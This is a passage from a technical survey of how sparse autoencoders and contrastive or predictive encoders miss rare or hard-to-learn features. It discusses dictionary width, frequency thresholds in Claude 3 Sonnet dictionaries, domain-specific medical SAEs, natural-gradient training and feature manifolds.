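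Chen and colleagues found similar effects with visible objects, which, unlike random binary channels, occur in real images. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. When both were the same size, a linear classifier on SimCLR's representation recognized the fixed-size digit with 98.7 percent accuracy. When the other digit grew to 80 × 80 pixels, accuracy on the fixed-size one fell to 20.3 percent, close to the 16.5 percent of an untrained network. With a lower temperature, it fell only to 39.9 percent. A network trained with labels stayed at about 99 percent throughout.

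SimCLR had no such difficulty with up to eight equal-sized digits on one canvas. The difficulty arose when one digit was much easier to use than another, and the number of objects mattered much less.

### When a larger embedding helps

The embedding, a contrastive encoder's output vector, can still be too small. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, prove when this causes suppression in a linear encoder. In their model, every example has a class feature, a subclass feature and one of several irrelevant features, plus noise. All features lie in perpendicular directions. If the classes are dogs and cats, the subclass might be whether the animal is fluffy, and the irrelevant features might describe the background.

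If there are K features in total, K − 2 of them are irrelevant. Each irrelevant feature appears in a fraction 1/(K − 2) of the examples. Writing φ for a feature's strength, the variances are

$$\text{class: } \phi_1^2 \qquad \text{subclass: } \phi_2^2 \qquad \text{irrelevant: } \frac{\phi_k^2}{K-2}$$

The variance of an irrelevant feature is its frequency times its squared strength, the same quantity that sets the value of a latent in an SAE. The theorem lists these variances with an entry of 1 for the encoder's constant offset. If the embedding has p ≤ K dimensions and the class feature's variance isn't among the p largest entries, the solution with the smallest weights does not depend on the class at all.

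In an example with four features and a four-dimensional embedding, the class has variance 0.64, the subclass has variance 1, and one irrelevant feature has strength 1.3, which gives it a variance of about 0.85. If the other irrelevant feature has strength 1, its variance is 0.5 and the class takes the fourth place. If its strength rises to 1.2, its variance becomes 0.72 and the class drops out, even though the class feature itself has not changed. When Xue and colleagues trained linear encoders by gradient descent, the class feature disappeared at the predicted crossing point.

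Even here, the size of the embedding alone doesn't determine whether the encoder represents the class, because the same theorem shows that another solution with an equally low loss does represent it. The encoder loses the class only if training is biased toward small weights. Xue and colleagues argue that gradient descent has a bias of this kind toward simple solutions, but they don't prove that it always reaches the solution with the smallest weights.

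Larger embeddings did help in their experiments with deep networks. On CIFAR-100 images with one random bit added, accuracy on 20 broad classes rose from 23.5 to 57.4 percent as they made the network and its embedding 32 times wider. A wider network would probably do better even without the random bit, so relieving suppression may not account for the whole gain. On MNIST with 15 random bits, enlarging the embedding didn't solve the problem.

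According to Xue and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2020) had already reported a similar limit. In that earlier work, colourful background objects suppressed the learning of the handwritten digits in front of them, particularly when the alterations left colours unchanged, and a larger embedding didn't prevent this. Li and colleagues attributed the problem to optimization. They argued that the contrastive loss has local minima, solutions that no small change improves, in which a feature is missing, and that training stops at one of these although a better solution exists.

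Another theorem by Xue and colleagues shows that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss without learning the class feature. They assume that there are so many irrelevant features that nearly every example has one no other example shares, and that augmentations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact. The minimum-loss solution with the smallest weights then doesn't represent the class, however large the embedding is. Adding dimensions can prevent suppression when the embedding has too few to hold all the features, but it doesn't change which features identify an example most reliably.

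Labels can help a contrastive encoder learn features it would otherwise miss when images contain random bits. Xue and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with a version that also treats images of the same class as matching pairs. On MNIST with random bits, accuracy rose from 61 to 79 percent. The random bits don't indicate an image's class, so the encoder had to learn about the digits to match images by class.

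### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can also serve as a world model. Its encoder turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor uses the current vector to predict the next one. Since the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, it can make prediction easier by leaving out anything hard to predict. A regularizer stops the encoder from giving every observation the same vector.

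That would seem to rule out unpredictable features, including useful ones. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it doesn't, because encoders select features in sets. Let Y_t(S) be the values at time t of all the features in a set S. Among the sets that fit the encoder's capacity, they prove that ideal training selects one that maximizes

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

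This is the mutual information between the set's current and next values, or how many bits of information the current values provide about the next ones. A "predictive closure" is a set whose current values predict its own next values as well as possible.

Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides or stops according to the light's previous colour. Each takes one bit to represent, and neither predicts its own next value. Together, though, they carry one bit of information about their next values, because the light's current colour predicts the cyclist's next movement. An encoder with room for two bits would therefore encode this pair rather than two bits of random noise. If two features that never change within a video were available, it would encode those instead, because their current values predict both of their next values.

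Levy and colleagues tested the idea on collages of CIFAR-10 images with an encoder limited to three dimensions. In one experiment, a random binary light influenced which of two images would be replaced in the next frame. As they strengthened that influence, probes recovered the light's value more accurately, even though its next value remained unpredictable.

Another experiment by Levy and colleagues comes very close to isolating crowding out. Each frame contained two pairs of images, and the images within a pair could predict each other's next values. They strengthened one connection within the second pair and left the first pair unchanged. Probes then recovered the second pair better and the first pair worse. The first pair had become no harder to predict or to see, so competition from the second pair must account for the decline.

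More structure can also be a disadvantage. When a group of mutually predictive images grew from two to 16, the whole group no longer fitted, and the encoder represented its members less well. At 16, the encoder represented a competing pair better than the group. All these results come from deliberately tiny encoders and artificial videos, so they support the direction of the effects but don't show how large the effects are in practice.

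The theory also explains how such an encoder can drop what a task requires. Levy and colleagues discuss an experiment by Pendharkar (2026) in which a random visual cue determined which action earned a reward. The cue predicted nothing else in the video, and the training objective didn't include the reward, so probes could barely recover the cue. DreamerV3 has almost the opposite weakness, since it may store random content because that content covers many pixels.

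### Easy features take up more variance

In all these experiments, a feature's absence from a representation matters because some task needs that feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a feature responsible for much of the variance must also be important to the network. They trained networks to compute several features of their inputs at once and output all of them, so every feature was relevant by design.

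Some features were easy to extract almost directly from the input, while others required combining several parts of it nonlinearly. Even after the networks had learned both kinds equally well, the easy features accounted for more of the variance in their internal representations. Features that a network learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variance.

An SAE trained on such a network would show the same imbalance, because reconstructing strong features reduces its loss more. If it had too few latents for every feature, it would represent an easy feature before an equally common hard one, even though the network computes both equally well. A dictionary can therefore miss a feature that a task needs even when no irrelevant feature has displaced it.

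## Rare concepts in general and domain-specific dictionaries

Under the approximation p a² for the value of a latent, representing a concept that appears a tenth as often reduces an SAE's loss a tenth as much, regardless of how much someone needs that concept. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show how far this holds in a large language model.

### Which concepts get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave Claude a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept or part of it. An explanation about mid-century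 physicists and "especially" Feynman narrowly qualified, but one that said "such as" Feynman did not.

Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each word occurs in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

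| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Frequency with even odds of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | just below 1 in 12 million |

This roughly matches the simple rule from the first section, which assigns N latents to the N most frequent features. Under Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, the nth most common item has frequency c/n for some constant c. The rarest feature that N latents can cover then has frequency c/N, so doubling the number of live latents halves that frequency. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as a speculative explanation, but they do state the practical consequence, that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

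The model clearly knows things for which its dictionary has no latent. Why the latents are missing is harder to establish. About 22 million latents in the largest dictionary were dead, so the missing boroughs did not lack a place in the dictionary. Training had simply failed to put most of it to use. (The count of dead latents may be a little high. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, and a working latent that fires on one token in 12 million would stay silent through such a sample about 43 percent of the time.)

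The larger dictionaries may also have trained for longer. Templeton and colleagues found that extra computing power is best used to increase both the number of latents and the number of training steps. A wider dictionary trained this way gets more examples of every rare concept, which could lower the threshold even if width itself had no effect. Some of the added latents also went to concepts that the smaller dictionaries already covered. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven that were more specific.

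The reconstruction can still preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A classifier that combines several latents might therefore detect a concept that a search for a single latent would miss.

### Known features with equal and unequal frequencies

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them, with moderately varied strengths. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so every feature could have its own latent, and on average enough latents could be active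 to represent every feature present.

They compared four SAE architectures. TopK limits the number of active latents per activation, while BatchTopK limits the number per batch. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays off. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

At first, every feature appeared equally often, in 1 of every 160 activations. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The other three methods explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Because all the features were equally common and none was irrelevant, competition from common structure can't explain the failure. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit makes training less likely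 to settle on a different set of directions that reconstructs the activations equally well.

They then varied the frequencies from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK's recovery fell to 43 percent. The others recovered between 7 and 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common, although Matryoshka SAEs missed some of the most common features and recovered a few of medium frequency instead.

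The drop in TopK's score is the clearest evidence here that rarity does harm, because TopK had solved the problem at the same width when frequencies were equal. The other three did better with unequal frequencies, presumably because very common features stand out. Korznikov and colleagues blame the reconstruction objective for favouring frequent features. That can't be the full explanation when there are as many latents as features, because a rare feature can get a latent without displacing a common one. Either the spare latents went to further versions or combinations of common features, or the rare features were never learned properly.

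All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance in this second test, even though TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. Explained variance is uninformative here because it depends mostly on the common features. A calculation from the feature frequencies shows that the most common 9 percent of features carry about 59 percent of the variance, and the most common 43 percent carry nearly 99 percent, so the score would hardly change if the less common half disappeared. The three weaker architectures also explained more variance than their recovered features can account for, so they must have reconstructed some of the remainder with latents that match no single feature.

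A frequency-neutral measure avoids this by scoring each feature separately and then averaging over features instead of tokens. One example is the share of features recovered, on which the one-latent dictionary in the first section's example would score 50 percent, though it explained 97 percent of the variance. Computing this share requires knowing what the features are. On real activations, the nearest equivalent is a count like Templeton and colleagues', in which a rare element such as hafnium would weigh as much as iron.

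Real features also tend to occur together, but the artificial ones were independent, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other architectures. Allowing 100 active latents raised it to 0.83 for TopK and to at most 0.50 for the others. The tight limit on active latents therefore explained part of the shortfall but not the gap between architectures.

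### Random directions on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual evaluations on real activations would reveal such failures. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the first baseline, the decoder directions were fixed. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In the third, the encoder was fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

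The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing score measures how well a classifier recognizes a labelled concept from one latent. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact and leaves others unchanged, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
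|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe a sample of latents and then predict from the descriptions when each latent fires. The predictions were right 88 percent of the time for the SAE with the nearly fixed decoder and 90 percent for the trained SAE.

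No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every test, so their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. They reach it by taking the best baseline separately for each test. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

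The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a latent that may turn until its cosine similarity with its starting direction is 0.8 can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to where it started. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a direction. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

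So a dictionary can score fairly high on these tests even if it has learned little about which directions the model uses. The tests also use common concepts, such as professions, languages, product sentiment and news topics. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will probably correlate with a broad topic by chance. A good score therefore doesn't show that the dictionary covers rare concepts. The experiment isn't evidence of crowding out, though, because it doesn't compare how dictionaries represent common and rare features.

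### What the missing part of an activation contains

Another way to look for missing features is to examine what a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error into two parts. If x is an activation and SAE(x) its reconstruction, they fit the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation itself:

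$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

If a dictionary has no latent for a feature whose direction is nearly perpendicular to all other features' directions, the feature's whole contribution ends up in the error. A linear map can predict that contribution by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. Missing features should therefore show up mostly as linear error. Heavy superposition weakens this argument, because a linear map cannot fully separate overlapping features.

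Engels and colleagues applied the method to public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The linear map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as L0 did. Since a wider dictionary learns more features, this suggests that the features still missing are in the linear part. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were harder to interpret.

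For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, they fitted a curve to the share of variance that a dictionary of width W leaves unexplained at an L0 near 60:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, from about 0.125 at 16,384 latents to 0.033 at a million. On this fit, features that a wider dictionary would add account for about 40 percent of the smaller dictionary's error and 15 percent of the larger one's. The constant 0.186 would remain at any width, and consists of about 0.122 of nonlinear error and 0.064 of linear error. This split depends on the trend continuing well beyond the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues measured. If it does, most of a million-latent dictionary's reconstruction error does not come from a shortage of latents.

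But these shares are still weighted by variance. A feature that occurs on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to either part, so the error could include all the missing boroughs and still be very small.

### Dictionaries trained only on medical text

Narrowing the training data raises the value of a latent for a rare feature and also gives the SAE more examples to learn from. If a disease appears on 1 token in a million in general text and 1 in 5,000 in medical text, 49 million tokens of medical text contain about 9,800 examples of it, compared with about 49 in the same amount of general text.

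*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on general text. At every L0 tested, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance. Replacing the language model's activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions also worsened its predictions less than using the Gemma Scope reconstructions did.

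Their examples of latents show the kind of difference they hoped for. The medical dictionary had latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. Gemma Scope's latents on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". But these are selected examples, and the contrast isn't perfect. The medical list also has a latent for negation and one that responds to "prolapse" of both the mitral valve and the uterus, which have little in common medically besides the word, and Gemma Scope's list includes a latent for medical imaging.

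O'Neill and colleagues also scored how well a written description predicts when each latent fires, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma Scope's latent for "a" and "an" scored 0.943, and the medical dictionary's latent for taste sensations scored 0.94. A high score evidently means that a latent is easy to describe, whether or not it is relevant to medicine.

A learner that minimizes average error over medical text should do better on that text than one that minimizes it over all kinds of text, so a gain in explained variance is not surprising. The medical text was also unusually uniform. About 94 percent of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice questions for medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the questions into the same format so that fewer latents would have to represent the structure of the text. Part of the gain may therefore come from the SAEs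 learning exam questions rather than medicine.

There is no comparison with an SAE trained by the same recipe on 49 million tokens of general text, so the effect of the data can't be separated from differences in training between the medical SAEs and Gemma Scope. A lack of training data is an unlikely reason for the lower scores of Gemma Scope's SAEs, since they were trained on billions of tokens.

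Engels and colleagues' split of the error into a linearly predictable part and a nonlinear remainder provides a better test of whether narrowing the data recovered missing features. O'Neill and colleagues found that a linear map could predict less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, as would be expected if the medical dictionary had learned features that the general one lacked. But the nonlinear error was larger for the medical SAEs, although O'Neill and colleagues describe it as smaller. They measure it as the share of the activations' total variance that remains unexplained after adding the best linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction. The total error may well be smaller, since the linear part shrank.

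The cost in coverage is unknown, because O'Neill and colleagues' main results include no test on general text. A dictionary of this kind has no reason to keep latents for features that never occur in exam questions. That may not matter to someone who only studies how a model answers such questions. It would matter for a medical chatbot, whose users might write in slang, describe a crisis at home or ask for something dangerous. The choice of training text thus becomes a decision about what counts as relevant, made before anyone has looked inside the model. (The same dependence on data can work in a user's favour, as when SAEs trained on chats pick up refusals that SAEs trained on ordinary text miss.)

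A small general dictionary can also be combined with a small specialized one. Before the medical experiments, researchers compared three ways to adapt an SAE to school and college textbooks, using the earlier model Gemma 2B: continuing to train a general SAE on the textbooks, training a small new SAE on the textbooks alone, and training a small SAE to reconstruct only what the general SAE had missed. The first two preserved the model's predictions on textbook text marginally better than the third.

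However, continued training produced almost no new latents. The encoder hardly changed, and each latent kept its interpretation, so the better score came from small adjustments to existing latents. The medical results call for the same caution, since better reconstruction on a subject doesn't have to mean that the dictionary has learned more of that subject's concepts.

The SAE trained on the general SAE's leftover error found latents that were rarer in web text and less similar to the general dictionary's. In a blind test on mathematics, two raters judged these latents more specific to the subject than those of the small SAE trained directly on textbooks, and the results for biology were similar. The general SAE had already accounted for properties such as "this token is a verb", so representing them again would have done little to reduce the small SAE's error. This comparison is closer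 to a test of crowding out than changing the data is, because both small SAEs saw the same textbooks and only one had to represent the common structure. The method also keeps general coverage, since the two dictionaries are used together. The evidence comes from one model and a few subjects, with 100 latents rated per dictionary.

### Rare features learn slowly

The dead latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary and the rare features that TopK missed both suggest that a dictionary can have room for a rare feature and still not learn it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain why this might happen. Consider one feature with true direction d*, present on a fraction p of tokens, and a latent whose current direction is d. The latent only receives a correction when the feature is present. Averaged over tokens, gradient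 descent with learning rate η therefore changes the direction at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = -\eta\,p\,(d - d^*)$$

and the error shrinks as e^(−ηpt). A feature on 1 token in 100,000 takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one on 1 token in 100, even if each has a latent to itself. Balestriero and LeCun's image autoencoders were slow to learn low-variance components in much the same way.

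The remedy is to divide each update by the feature's frequency. Vafaii and colleagues do this with a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probability distribution rather than by how far it moves the parameters. They prove that all parts of the dictionary then learn at the same rate. The proof assumes that the estimates of which latents are active stay fixed and that the frequencies used in the correction match the actual ones.

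Most SAEs are trained with Adam, which enlarges steps for parameters with small gradients. Under further simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam reduces the disparity without removing it. In their analysis, if 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest under plain gradient descent, and at least 128 times as long under Adam.

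Their model, BeFOND, also drops the standard SAE encoder, which computes each latent's activation in one pass. It instead revises its estimates of the activations over several steps, with overlapping latents suppressing each other. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to working out whether rain or a sprinkler made the grass wet. A wet roof makes rain more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely because rain already explains the wet grass. They prove that when features overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation cannot in general reproduce this reasoning.

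The BeFOND evaluation used a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and gave every dictionary 16,384 latents. One score covers only the rarest quarter of the features. It measures how accurately a latent detects each feature, counting both misses and false alarms, and averages the results so that every feature counts equally, however rare it is. BeFOND did better than all the standard SAEs on this score and on recovering features overall. Every dictionary had the same number of latents, enough for all the features, so the standard SAEs' lower scores must come from how they infer or learn.

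The gain is harder to divide between faster learning of rare features and better inference. Vafaii and colleagues also trained separately tuned versions with ordinary gradients, which recovered fewer features and needed more updates. Removing the interactions between latents also hurt recovery, and the damage grew as features overlapped more. Learning and inference also depend on each other, because a latent can only learn a rare feature if the SAE detects when the feature is present.

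A different change to training had a similar effect on a much smaller problem. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) used 100 latents for 100 artificial features whose frequencies followed a version of Zipf's law. They trained the latents in a fixed order, so the early ones had to reconstruct the data without the later ones, and froze each in turn. The average similarity between the latents and the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81.

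Neither result removes the limit set by dictionary width. Dividing updates by frequency changes how quickly a latent learns, but if there are more features than latents, some features still cannot have their own latent.

The results on Gemma-2-2B are encouraging but less specific. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several standard SAEs on 50 million tokens, with up to 524,288 latents. At that width, BeFOND's best single latents classified 78.9 percent of examples correctly on average over 113 tasks. The best standard SAE they trained reached 77.4 percent, as did a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens. The gap was larger for editing facts, where BeFOND scored 0.83 and the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.76. BeFOND needs more computation per token than a standard SAE because it runs several inference steps for each activation.

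BeFOND's classification accuracy also rose more with width, by 1.8 percentage points between 16,384 and 524,288 latents, compared with about 0.6 for the two leading standard architectures. Some of the plateau seen in wider dictionaries may therefore come from training that uses the extra latents poorly. If so, failing to recover a concept by adding width is even weaker evidence against crowding out. But the classification tasks don't separate rare concepts from common ones. Repeating the count of elements and boroughs with a BeFOND dictionary would show whether the frequency threshold falls when the number of live latents stays the same. Nobody has yet done this.

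## Curved features that can take up many latents

Vafaii and colleagues' results suggest that standard training often uses the extra latents of a wide dictionary poorly. Michaud and colleagues describe a case in which even perfect training might find few new features. If a feature varies continuously, each latent added for it can lower the loss further, even the thousandth. A few common features of this kind could then take up much of a dictionary while rarer features get no latent.

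### Points on a circle

In Mistral-7B, a small open language model, activations for the names of the months lie on a ring in calendar order. When Dalili and Mahdavi moved activations around this ring, the model's calendar predictions changed (*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). Researchers call a feature that varies continuously over several dimensions a feature manifold.

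Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents for it, pointing in evenly spaced directions. If only one latent can be active, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest direction, with squared error sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, they reproduce every point exactly. Their strengths then add up to more than 1 for any point between them, so adding latents still reduces the L1 penalty.

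| Latents | Average squared error with one active | Average total strength with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Every doubling helps, though by less each time.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove something similar for hollow spheres of any dimension, where every point has the same magnitude. Although a set of perpendicular directions can reproduce all the points, adding any other direction from the same space lowers the loss, provided λ is positive and not too large. The proof covers only the L1 penalty. It also assumes that every activation gets its best possible code, which a real encoder may not find.

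A hard limit on active latents can push much harder towards extra directions. If at most k latents can be active for a d-dimensional feature of magnitude t, and k is less than d, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For an eight-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by 128 when one latent is active, but only by 2 when four are active.

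### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues adapted their model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which explains why the error of neural networks falls as a power law when the networks grow. As in the simple case from the first section, each latent serves one feature and different features are perpendicular, so the loss splits into a separate part for each feature. But a feature can now fill a subspace of several dimensions and have several latents, whose directions stay within that subspace. Training reduces to choosing how many latents nᵢ each feature gets:

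$$\text{minimize } \sum_i p_i\,L(n_i) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents, and N is the width. Both are assumed power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)} \qquad\qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large α means frequencies fall quickly with rank. A small β means a feature's loss falls slowly as latents are added, so even its thousandth latent is worth having. Sharma and Kaplan give a reason to expect a smaller β for features with more dimensions in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). In their theory, the loss of a network fitted to a d-dimensional manifold falls with an exponent of about 4/d, although they count the network's parameters rather than latents.

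In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss, so the last latent given to each feature must save the same amount. That saving is proportional to

$$p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

Setting it equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Let D be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them gets about one, so nᵢ is about (D/i)^γ, and adding up all the latents gives

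$$N \approx D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows in proportion to D^(1−γ). The powers of D combine to give D ∝ N, so the number of features found keeps pace with the width. Michaud and colleagues call this the benign regime. If β is below α, the sum levels off at a constant, and

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

This is the pathological regime. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the dictionary's width multiplies the number of features found by about 1.62, and making it a thousand times wider multiplies that number by only 126. By the formula for nᵢ, the most common feature takes at least a third of the latents and the ten most common take at least 70 percent, however wide the dictionary is.

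This concentration minimizes the loss, so better training would not remove it. It would also be hard to detect. In the model, the total loss falls as N^(−α) or N^(−β), whichever is slower. The frequency a feature needs to get a latent falls as N^(−(1+α)) or N^(−(1+β)), again whichever is slower. Neither Engels and colleagues' curve of unexplained variance nor the set of frequency thresholds in Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore enough to identify which regime a dictionary is in, because that requires separate estimates of α and β.

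### How quickly frequencies fall

Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the firing rate fell as rank to the power −0.74 in a dictionary with 16,000 latents, and to the power −0.57 in one with 32,000. They conclude that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. But in their model, frequency falls as rank to the power −(1 + α), so these slopes would give an α between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α would put the dictionaries in the benign regime for any positive β.

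They also suggest a more speculative estimate, based on how language model loss falls with model size. If features correspond to the units of skill that a growing model acquires one by one, published scaling laws imply an α of 0.07 or 0.34. The table shows what each value would mean if β were 0.05.

| Basis for the estimate | α | Growth in features when width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates, using the model's exponent | −0.43 to −0.26 | 2.00 times |
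| Language-model scaling laws | 0.07 or 0.34 | 1.97 or 1.72 times |
| Firing rates, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.62 to 1.53 times |

An α of 0.07 is technically in the pathological regime, but the loss of efficiency would hardly matter.

Michaud and colleagues warn that latents which share a manifold would distort the firing rates. If a common feature has many latents, each fires on only some of the feature's occurrences, so the ranked firing rates look flatter than the true feature frequencies. Under the model, with α at 0.5, β at 0.05 and 16,000 latents, and with each feature's latents sharing its occurrences equally, the most active latent would fire only about 1.5 times as often as the least active. The measured slope implies a 30-fold difference between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. Gemma Scope therefore doesn't look like a dictionary in which every feature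 takes up latents on this scale, though a few such features among many ordinary ones would be much harder to rule out.

### How soon a feature has enough latents

Michaud and colleagues measured β by training SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On higher-dimensional hollow hyperspheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For six to eight dimensions, β was roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents.

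Real features also vary in strength. When the points had magnitudes between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at around two latents per dimension. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs one for each direction along an axis, and two per dimension are enough to reproduce any point. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime occurring in practice.

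The likely explanation is how the encoder works. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires when the activation's projection onto its encoder direction passes a threshold. For the latent to detect a point of magnitude 0.5 in exactly that direction, the threshold can't be above 0.5. A point of magnitude 2 passes the same threshold even when it lies 75 degrees away. The latent can't distinguish a weak point close to its encoder direction from a strong point far from it, so it can't specialize in a small patch of the manifold.

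TopK compares latents with one another instead of using a fixed threshold, but it can reach the same solution. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations that each combined four of 256 known features. With 64 active latents, the SAEs used 2.0 latents for a one-dimensional feature, 8.1 for a four-dimensional one and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one. With 32 active latents, the count for 16-dimensional features rose to 647, though some of those latents may belong to other features, since the count includes any latent whose direction overlaps with the subspace. Features with up to 12 dimensions still needed about two latents per dimension or fewer. The variance explained within the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 93 percent to 47 percent. A tight limit on active latents can therefore also use up a lot of width.

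If features saturate at two latents per dimension, the number of features found still grows in proportion to width, but each feature takes up more latents. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) gives some idea of how many in Qwen 3.5. It uses autoencoders whose latents can each cover several dimensions, and five dimensions were enough to describe most latents of one type. A five-dimensional feature would take up ten latents in a saturated SAE. But some of the multidimensional latents combined overlapping directions, so their dimensions don't necessarily match those of single features.

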